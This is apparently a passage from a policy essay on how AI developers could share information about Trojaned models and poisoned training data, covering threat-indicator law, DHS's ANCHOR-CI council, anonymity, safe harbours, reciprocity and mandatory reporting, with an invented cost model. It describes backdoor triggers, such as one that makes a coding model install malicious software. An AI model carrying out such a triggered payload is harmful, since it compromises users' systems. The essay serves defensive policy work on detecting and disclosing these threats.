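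| What a developer shares | Is it an indicator? |
|---|---|
| The server from which a payload downloads a program | Yes, as with ordinary malware |
| A trigger that makes an agent run an attacker's commands | Probably, as a method of exploiting a vulnerability |
| A hash of the Trojaned weights | Probably, if weights count as software |
| Addresses and hashes of poisoned documents | Probably, if the Trojan threatens a computer system |
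| A whole dataset with a few poisoned documents | Mostly not, because the clean documents aren't necessary to identify the threat |
| A trigger that makes a chatbot insult a politician | Doubtful, because no security control fails |

The payload therefore matters more than the trigger. "Copper almanac" could be an indicator if it makes a coding model install malicious software, but probably not if it only makes the model recommend one brand of shoes. A vulnerability counts even if nobody planted it, so a developer wouldn't have to prove sabotage before sharing it.

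The Act also requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, such as the names of innocent people on a poisoned web page.

Even if most of these answers are right, a company's lawyers may want more certainty than "probably". Congress could remove much of the doubt by stating that triggers, Trojaned weights and poisoned training data count as indicators. The House bill's definition of AI might help, but it doesn't by itself settle what an indicator is.

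### What ANCHOR-CI adds

The Department of Homeland Security established ANCHOR-CI in July 2026 as a framework for talks between the government and operators of critical infrastructure. Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), a summary of the official notice, describes it as a group of several councils that advise the department through CISA's director. According to Executive Gov, its initial term is two years, which the secretary can extend.

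The notice's main legal protection, which CyberScoop quotes, is an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. That law normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and make their records available. Under the exemption, a bank and an AI developer could discuss a suspected Trojan with CISA in a closed meeting.

The exemption from open-meeting rules is useful but quite narrow. It doesn't protect a company from a customer's lawsuit or an antitrust claim, so members would still need the 2015 Act for that. It also doesn't automatically shield every document they give the government from freedom-of-information requests. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when the government might have to disclose such information. ANCHOR-CI is also a place for advice and discussion, so a security team that wants to distribute a hash within an hour would need another channel.

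### The reporter pays and its competitors gain

Even perfect legal protection wouldn't give a developer much reason to report. Suppose five competing developers train on similar data, and one of them, the fictional company Alder, discovers a poisoned dataset. Alder has already removed the data and repaired its own model. Reporting the discovery would cost it $5 million:

- $1 million in staff time
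- $1 million in legal risk
- $3 million in lost customers

The report would save each of the other four companies $3 million, or $12 million in total. The five companies together would be at least $7 million better off if Alder reported, but Alder would be $5 million worse off. Some of its lost customers might move to the companies it had helped.

In general, if a report costs the reporter *c* and saves each of the other *n* − 1 companies an amount *b*, it is worthwhile for the group when

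(*n* − 1)*b* > *c*

The reporter has no financial reason to care about the left side. These amounts are invented, and real companies may have other motives, such as a sense of responsibility or fear that someone else will reveal the problem first. But the imbalance exists whenever most of the benefit goes to others.

### Anonymous reporting

If nobody learns that the report came from Alder, Alder keeps its customers and the cost falls from $5 million to $2 million. But the exchange has only five members, so each recipient knows that the report came from one of the other four. If there is a 25% chance that customers find out, the expected cost is $2.75 million.

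Anonymity works better for reports about data than for reports about models. Readers can infer little from a poisoned website's address about which developer found it, but a report about Saltmarsh-8B has to include the model's name, which identifies the publisher. The person who discovered the Trojan could still stay anonymous, which would help a customer or an employee who fears retaliation.

The exchange also needs a way to reject false reports, or a company could anonymously accuse a competitor's model of having a Trojan. The organisation running the exchange should therefore know who sent each report, even if the members don't.

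### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise that a company won't face certain legal consequences if it reports a problem. American aviation combines this with confidentiality. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days.

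A safe harbour would remove Alder's $1 million in legal risk. With reliable anonymity as well, a report would cost Alder only the $1 million in staff time, which is still more than it gains from reporting.

The protection also needs limits. If it covered every Trojan a company reported, a developer could ignore obvious security problems and then escape responsibility by filing a report. A reasonable rule would stop regulators and customers from using the report itself as evidence, but let them use evidence from other sources. A customer whose passwords were stolen could still sue, using the code the model wrote as evidence.

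The Trump administration is considering something similar for infrastructure operators. On 12 November, the AI task force discussed how operators could share details of vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. If a hospital could safely report strange behaviour in a model, investigators might learn about a Trojan even if the model's developer didn't disclose it.

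### Reciprocity

Alder would have a financial reason to report if the other companies did the same. If each of the five makes one such discovery a year and reports it, Alder pays $5 million for its own report and saves $12 million from the others' reports, a net gain of $7 million. If the exchange excludes companies that don't contribute, Alder does better by reporting than by staying outside.

At these costs, an exchange needs at least three members to be worthwhile. With only two, each company would pay $5 million to save $3 million. A member also loses money if it makes far more discoveries than the others. If Alder makes *k* discoveries for every one that each other company makes, its net gain in millions is 12 − 5*k*, so it should leave once *k* is above 2.4. A large developer with an excellent security team could easily exceed that ratio.

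If anonymity and a safe harbour cut the cost of each report to $1 million, Alder would benefit from staying until it made 12 times as many discoveries as each of the others. The gain from keeping quiet while still reading everyone else's reports would also fall, from $5 million to $1 million.

Members that withhold findings are hard to catch, because a company that reports nothing may have found nothing. The exchange could require members to search their data for every shared indicator and report the result, even if they find no matches. An auditor could later compare a sample of those reports with each member's preserved records. But this check won't reveal a new Trojan that a member discovers and doesn't record.

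### Mandatory reporting

A law could require Alder to report and fine it for staying silent. If the regulator had only a 5% chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh the $5 million cost of reporting. If other protections had already reduced that cost to $1 million, the fine would have to exceed only $20 million.

A reporting duty can also discourage companies from testing their models, since a developer that never tests has nothing to report. A law would therefore need to require some testing as well as reporting. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with one another if joining an exchange can trigger a duty to report to regulators. The Forum represents companies that would have to obey such rules, so it has an interest in keeping them light, but the warning is plausible.

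*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and discusses the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. For Trojans, mandatory reporting could cover only those a developer has confirmed in a released model, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The Illinois audit law would usually not require a report in such a case. Suspicious documents and unexplained scanner alarms could stay in the voluntary channel, where a mistake does less damage.

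The reporting deadline should depend on the type of information. A developer can send a model's name and hash within a few days, but may need months to find out how the Trojan got in. The Forum makes the related point that reports are unreliable when their deadlines assume a finished investigation.

Developers could also impose such a duty on themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body could require members to report confirmed Trojans. But smaller companies may distrust it. According to InfoCom, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, has argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could let them set the rules for everyone else and protect their lead. Unless membership were mandatory, a publisher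 could also avoid reporting its Trojans by not joining.
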